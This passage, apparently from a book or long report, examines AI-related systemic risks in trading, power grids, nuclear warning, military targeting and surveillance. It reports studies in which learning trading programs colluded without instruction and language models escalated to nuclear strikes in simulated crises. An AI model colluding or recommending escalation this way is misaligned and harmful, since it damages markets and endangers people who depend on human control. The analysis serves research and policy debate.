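Min and Borch (2022) interviewed 189 market participants for *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. They argue that firms should adopt careful safety practices, but that under some market conditions those practices can make the whole market less stable. A regulator who inspected the firms one by one could approve all of them and miss this risk.

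Later research and a criminal case have added to the official account of the cause. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found from detailed trading records that high-frequency firms hadn't changed their behaviour when prices fell. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to this kind of deceptive trading.

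### Knight Capital and an old piece of code

Two years later, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. Nobody noticed that the eighth still had an old function, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

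The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old function. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the switch on. That server kept sending orders without registering that it had already bought or sold the shares, and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

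Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault, and a competitor soon acquired the firm. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. But the wider market kept working. Other firms had no reason to run the same faulty code, and Knight bore most of its losses itself.

Neither accident required machine learning. Knight's server followed fixed instructions, as did the mutual fund's program. The high-frequency firms kept their methods secret, and some had probably fitted them to past data, but the regulators' explanation relies on little more than a limit on how many contracts each firm would hold. These cases are good evidence about speed and coupling, but they provide little evidence about whether learned models would be worse.

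### What learned trading models could add

One worry is that models trained on similar data will reach similar conclusions and sell together, a financial form of the monoculture described earlier. Something like this happened in August 2007, before modern machine learning. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied funds that chose shares by statistical rules. Many of these funds lost heavily over three days, though their losses barely showed in the market as a whole. The most likely explanation is that one large fund had to sell quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that its rivals' formulas had also chosen, and the rivals then sold as well.

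Learned models might also be less prone to following the crowd than people are. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US central bank, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by giving language models a standard laboratory experiment on herding. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their private hints and herded less than people had, but when told to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable. The hints in the experiment were independent, whereas real funds that buy the same data may all receive the same hint.

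Another worry is that learning programs will learn to collude without anyone telling them to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In each round, their trading programs receive an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The programs use a simple form of trial and error called Q-learning. Each keeps a running estimate of how profitable every action has been in every situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

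Under full competition, the programs would have traded heavily on their information until the price reflected most of it and little profit remained. Instead they learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than full competition would have allowed. This happened in two ways. When random trading was light, a program could detect from the price that another had traded aggressively. All of them then traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to break from the pattern. When random trading was heavy, this threat was not possible, but the programs all learned the same mistake. Large orders gain or lose more by luck than small ones. After an unlucky loss from aggressive trading, a program seldom tried it again, so it never learned that the loss was due to luck.

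Dou and colleagues found that this collusion made prices less informative. That would harm savers and companies raising money, but it wouldn't lead to collapse, because cautious trading by these programs doesn't itself cause a crash. Herding is the more dangerous possibility. It is unclear how far either result applies to real markets, where participants are more varied and conditions don't stay the same for the very long periods these simulations need.

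### What financial supervisors know

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that trading models might take increasingly similar positions and amplify a shock. It also warned that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. The Bank's evidence on current use suggests that these risks are some way off. In a 2024 survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it.

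In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund looked for signs of machine-learning trading in market data. Funds that advertised AI-driven strategies replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020, which may have been herding. But there were few such funds, and "AI-driven" was often their own description. The IMF expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times and possibly more volatile under stress, and advised regulators to review their circuit breakers.

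A year later, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, examined whether authorities could measure these dangers. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) concluded that most were at an early stage of monitoring. They lacked data and common definitions, and struggled to tell how heavily firms relied on a particular AI supplier or how easily they could replace it. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI.

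Such tests would supply evidence that surveys can't. A survey can show how many funds use a learned model, but not whether they would sell the same assets at the same time. That depends on their holdings and on how the models respond to unfamiliar conditions. Supervisors could run the models of several large firms through the same simulated crisis and compare the resulting orders. If the orders were no more alike than those of human managers, the case for concern about herding would be much weaker.

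### One faulty update in 8.5 million computers

The kind of failure at a common supplier that the supervisors worry about has already happened outside finance. CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers, with the power to stop almost anything. Because new attacks appear constantly, the company used to send small updates to all these computers at once. According to its root cause analysis (2024), an update sent on 19 July 2024 required one part of the software to read 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece.

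CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. The software uses machine learning to detect attacks, though a different part of it failed.

The repair was much slower than the failure because many of the machines couldn't start up to receive a corrected file, so someone had to visit them one by one. Most airlines were close to normal within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its system for assigning crews had fallen far behind. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at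 $5.4 billion.

One shared component caused this worldwide failure, which came nowhere near a civilisational catastrophe. Most organisations didn't use the product, and those that did could usually switch to paper or other machines. The damage would have lasted longer if the update had destroyed data, or if technicians had needed the crashed computers to do the repairs. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of machines first, which gives it time to stop a bad one.

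### Machine learning in electricity grids

An electricity grid is less forgiving, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. The most common use of machine learning there is forecasting. Great Britain's system operator has used a solar forecast from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trains models on satellite images of clouds. In 2019, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a model that predicted the output of 700 megawatts of American wind power 36 hours ahead. They said it had raised the value of that electricity by about 20%, because the wind farms' owners could promise deliveries in advance.

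Forecasts can be wrong every day without causing a blackout, as long as grid operators don't rely on them completely. Operators keep spare capacity and normally run the grid so that it could lose any one large power station or line without failing. They also check proposed changes against physical simulations. Protective switches disconnect damaged lines within a fraction of a second, using fixed rules based on local measurements. A shared error is more dangerous if it leads an operator to keep too little in reserve on the day a power station fails.

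Researchers have gone further in simulation. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*, in which programs learn to reroute electricity around overloaded lines. One edition tested whether a program could warn a human operator before losing control. Giving such a program authority over a real grid is difficult partly because serious failures are rare and can't be caused deliberately, so there are few real examples to learn from. The European Union's AI Act also classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and so requires testing and human oversight.

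### Pauses, price limits and planned blackouts

A circuit breaker in a market halts trading after a large price move. The five-second pause in 2010 appears to have worked well. Terrence Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told the US Senate that the E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes. His company, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with bringing buyers back. CME has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' account gives the claim some support. The mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold most of the other 40,000 while prices were rising, so the market could absorb that much selling once buyers were present. Nobody can know whether they would have returned without the pause. An official advisory committee also thought five seconds might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another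 Flash Crash*.

Later experience has been mixed. American exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price leaves a set band, and halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Several pauses in a row made some funds harder to value. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and a working group of the exchanges concluded that it had worked as intended.

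China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced rules that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the scheme. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can happen, using a mathematical model in which investors who fear being unable to sell later sell sooner, which makes a halt more likely. The Chinese thresholds were also so close together that, after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day.

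Grid operators can't pause the whole system while people decide what to do, but they can disconnect part of it to save the rest. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England, and a gas-fired power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators disconnected within moments. Great Britain lost nearly 1,900 megawatts of supply and had only about 1,000 in reserve. Automatic switches cut off roughly 1.1 million customers, who accounted for about 5% of demand, and the rest of the country kept its electricity. Everyone had power again within about 45 minutes, but some trains took much longer to restart because they needed a technician to do it in person.

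The same kind of device failed to prevent a blackout on 28 April 2025, when almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. European grid operators found that excessive voltage had caused power stations to disconnect for their own protection, which pushed the voltage higher still. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it tends to raise voltage, so it couldn't stop the collapse. Engineers restored the grid using electricity from France and Morocco and power stations that can start unaided, and Spain's transmission network was working again by about four the next morning. A fault in software that all the neighbouring grids shared could take away that outside help, and recovery would then depend on how many power stations could start by themselves.

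## Military decision support and nuclear warning

A blackout or a market crash would have to set off many further failures before it threatened civilisation. Nuclear weapons threaten it more directly, because the destructive power already exists. Nine states own roughly 12,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia keep hundreds of theirs ready to launch within minutes. Software could contribute to a disaster by misleading or hurrying the people who control these weapons, even if it controlled none of them itself.

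In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists expect less soot, but few people doubt that such a war would be a civilisational catastrophe. This argument does not depend on advanced AI, but it remains unclear how much software adds to the chance of a launch.

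### From sensor to decision

Nuclear warning follows much the same sequence as the welfare agency's fraud scoring. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects that have risen above the horizon. Software then classifies each signal as a missile or something harmless, such as a space launch. Officers turn the result into an assessment and a list of options, and a national leader decides what to do.

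Errors can enter at every step. A sensor may detect something real but innocent. Engineers have no recordings of a genuine attack to train the classification software on, so they have to rely on tests and simulations. A summary for the leader may leave out an analyst's doubts. Time is also short. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take less than 15 minutes. After the checks and phone calls, a president could have under ten minutes to decide.

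The base-rate problem is also extreme here, because real attacks are so rare. As an example with invented figures, suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose too that the chance of a real attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
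|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 1% |
| Ordinary day, two sensors with independent errors agree | 99% |
| Ordinary day, two sensors agree, but half of one's false alarms also appear on the other | 2% |
| Crisis day, one sensor | 91% |

A second sensor is very valuable if its errors are independent of the first's, but otherwise it adds almost nothing. Two satellites that feed the same classification model could easily share its mistakes, which is another case of the monoculture problem. The crisis figure is worrying because leaders would be right to take an alarm in a crisis seriously, yet about one in eleven such alarms would still be false.

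Misclassification has already killed people in conventional war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame both human and machine failures, including errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

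### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko signalled that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received its data. The system soon showed four more missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were the worst in years.

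Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

The case shows that a person can catch an error by using knowledge the software lacks, here an idea of how a sensible enemy would attack. It doesn't show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet leadership would probably have waited for other evidence of an attack. Petrov later put his confidence at about 50–50. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, and one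 correct guess is weak evidence of how often people would guess correctly. Oko used no machine learning, so the case is evidence about automated warning in general.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A rule that officers should always overrule the machine when in doubt would have helped in 1983 but would not have prevented the 1988 shootdown.

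### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Experiments can measure how often people make each of these mistakes. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

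When the advice came from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but extensive knowledge seems to make them less willing. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the algorithm, which is not necessarily overreliance.

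Kahn and colleagues analysed the effects of good and bad AI advice separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Share of trials | Cadets | Civilians |
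|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and AI background. Both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, though some people who ignored good advice may simply have been confident in their first answer.

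This is fairly encouraging about future officers, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%. That is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference in how the groups treated advice remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. However, taking a picture quiz for a small amount of course credit is very different from making decisions in a bunker when missiles appear to be on the way.

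The experiment also couldn't test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and people therefore do nothing. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a system may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

### Target recommendations in recent wars

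Officers already approve or reject recommendations from software in conventional wars. Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said about 10% of the identifications were wrong and officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each before approving a strike.

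The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify targets independently. Based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

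Israel's use of such software is well established, but the software's error rate and the quality of the human checks are not. If both reported figures were right, the software would have wrongly marked some 3,700 people. If Kahn and colleagues are right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the threshold.

Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations. The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets in images and other data. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, one Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and their forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

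Some of those 2,000 people did work that a computer does better. But cutting the staff by 99% also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how long a person should spend on each target.

None of these systems chooses nuclear targets, but conventional strikes can affect nuclear warning. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that detects incoming missiles. There is no evidence that software recommended this target, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But a model that scored targets only on their military value would not account for the risk that an enemy would see the loss of such a radar as the start of a nuclear attack.

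### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could influence a crisis earlier, when staff ask for a summary of the intelligence or a list of options. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, all now obsolete, each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1–0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

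Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, both sides chose their actions at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

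All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios differed in other ways.

An obvious objection is that the game, unlike real government, had rules that rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A side that used nuclear weapons lost some of its forces, but it had no population to mourn or answer to. A player who understood the rules therefore had good reason to escalate. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The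 95% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the competition and asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time.

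The contrast with Payne's result is smaller than it looks, because his figure covers whole games, which involved about 31 separate choices on average. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 45% of games would include at least one. Even if a system rarely recommends a nuclear strike, the chance of one can become high over a long crisis if people follow its advice every time.

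Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once might mistake the answer for the model's settled assessment, even though asking again could well have produced a different one.

There is evidence that users can reduce the tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model,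 and didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. A carelessly written prompt might also make a model more aggressive, since such a small change in wording had such a large effect.

### Better warnings and cautious governments

Better data could also make nuclear war less likely. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. More sensors with independent errors would make such checks quicker and more reliable. Machine learning might also help, because harmless events such as reflected sunlight are common enough to learn from, even though real attacks are too rare.

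Governments have strong reasons to keep people in charge. A leader who automated the launch decision would give up the greatest power of the office and risk losing the country to a software fault. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s, but former officers say the system they built, Perimeter, left the final step to a crew in a deep bunker. The planners automated part of the process because they feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could respond, and other states might do so for the same reason.

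The danger from a false alarm depends largely on whether a state believes it must decide before the missiles land. A country with submarines that its enemies can't find can wait, and if nothing explodes, it will know the alarm was false. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may plan to launch on warning, in which case an error in the data could lead it to launch by mistake. Persuading states to abandon such plans might therefore reduce the danger more than any improvement in the software. Since 1998, India has sponsored a United Nations resolution that criticises keeping weapons on this kind of alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

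### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't legally binding and has no provision for inspections. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment.

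These promises cover the launch decision but not the information behind it, so a president could keep them and still order a launch because of a false warning.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although each had already said that humans would control the use of its nuclear weapons. The broader scope may be part of the reason, since the resolution could apply to many systems that never make a launch decision.

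A more general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States among the opponents. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a similar text in a UN committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Such General Assembly resolutions aren't binding either.

In 2026, states issued more statements on AI in nuclear command but reached no binding agreement. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told the UN that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons. By early December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had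 called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended that conference.

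## Surveillance, automation and the loss of popular control

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons means somebody can refuse to launch them. Rulers also depend on people who might refuse an order. In August 2024, after weeks of protest, Bangladesh's generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country shortly afterwards.

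There are two linked arguments that machine learning could weaken this limit on power. The first is that automated surveillance makes opposition so easy to detect and repress that a dictatorship could last indefinitely. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. The second argument, known as gradual disempowerment, is that states and companies consider ordinary people's interests partly because they need those people, and will need them less as machines take over their work.

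### Watching a whole population

By the late 1980s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Managing each of them took money or effort, and any of them could be lazy or disloyal.

Facial recognition does part of this work far more cheaply. Software finds each face in a camera's picture, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with those for photographs in a database. If two lists are similar enough, the system reports a match, with the time and place. Some matches will be wrong, but a police state has less reason to care about errors than a welfare agency answerable to courts. Questioning a few innocent people may even help the police by frightening everyone else.

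A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a little well-targeted repression could prevent a large protest. Suppose one person in a town of 100 will protest alone, a second will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the police detain the second person in advance, the third sees only one protester and stays at home, and so does everyone after her. Real crowds are less orderly, and the same mechanism can work against a regime, because one unexpected protester can restart the chain.

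*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of existing authoritarian practices rather than creating new ones, and that it lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. It adds that these practices aren't confined to dictatorships. One of its examples, China's Social Credit System, is rather weak because much of that system consists of court blacklists and company records, which officials can keep without machine learning.

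### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether automated surveillance reduces dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One, from 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

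Local police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest, and only slightly more just before it. The effect of the purchases is hard to measure because places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of software, so a simple comparison could make the software look useless or even harmful.

The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. Some weather conditions make protests more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in earlier purchases reduced the effect of such weather on unrest.

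| What the local government had bought | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | About a quarter |
| Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras for the police | At least half |
| Cameras for the police, without regard to facial recognition | No clear reduction |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |

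The last row makes it less likely that the result merely reflects competent or technology-minded local governments. But the estimate for the police is imprecise. It is 28% with all statistical controls included, and the standard error implies a plausible range of about 2% to 54%.

Although the weather is close to random, the purchases aren't, so the study could miss other changes that accompany them. A city that buys facial recognition might also recruit more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked two alternatives, police hiring and local leaders' prospects of promotion, and neither explained the result. They also stress that they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They measured local unrest, which is very different from the Communist Party's chance of losing power.

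Later events suggest the deterrent has limits. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the country's COVID-19 restrictions, despite the cameras. The police traced and questioned some of them afterwards, but within weeks the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only one of its reasons.

Two other findings bear on how long such a system could last. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. Government spending on repression therefore helped to fund better technology, which other governments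 could then buy.

### Do dictatorships last longer now?

In a 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. It was more common in advanced democracies (51%) than in closed autocracies (37%), but he counted any use of the technology, whatever its purpose. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the *AI-tocracy* team, reported that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. But they may not have caused it, since a government that was already becoming more repressive might also import more surveillance AI.

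The evidence on whether digital repression helps regimes survive longer is weaker. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. It also found that the typical dictatorship since 2000 had ruled for nearly 25 years, compared with about ten between 1946 and 2000. But digital repression includes ordinary censorship and internet shutdowns, and richer, better-organised regimes can afford more of it. Dictatorships had also begun to last longer before facial recognition was accurate enough to be much use.

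Making a dictatorship last indefinitely would take a far larger cut in its risk of collapse than making it last longer. Those 37 collapses amount to roughly 3% of regimes a year. At a constant 3%, a dictatorship would last 33 years on average, and cutting the risk by a quarter would raise this to 44 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, which is 98% lower.

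Suppressing protest isn't enough to keep a dictator in power, because insiders overthrow more dictators than protesters do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy accounted for 62, about a fifth. Surveillance can also help a dictator watch his generals, but the people who run it can turn on him. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed the country's president, Park Chung-hee.

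A dictatorship in one country also wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if the rest of the world remained free. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states are fairly stable except when a leader dies or when citizens can see that people elsewhere live better. A world government would remove that comparison. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. Cameras don't make a world government more likely, so everyday surveillance is better described as a risk factor that could help a global dictatorship survive if something else created one.

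### Why states and companies listen to people

A dictator with excellent surveillance still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns what would happen if he didn't, and extends the question to democracies and markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that large social systems give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. On this view, this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

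In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines did most of the work, most people could no longer rely on wages for their share of what the economy produces. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Workers and schools would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement. People might still grow richer, even as a shrinking share of economic activity served them. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

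Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary thinking to culture. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Machines that can write, spread and select content would loosen that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character with a little prompting. The paper accepts that this did little harm. Sydney also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it still depended heavily on human hosts.

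A "rentier state" lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Software might also replace police and soldiers who would otherwise refuse orders, and write laws too complicated for people to challenge.

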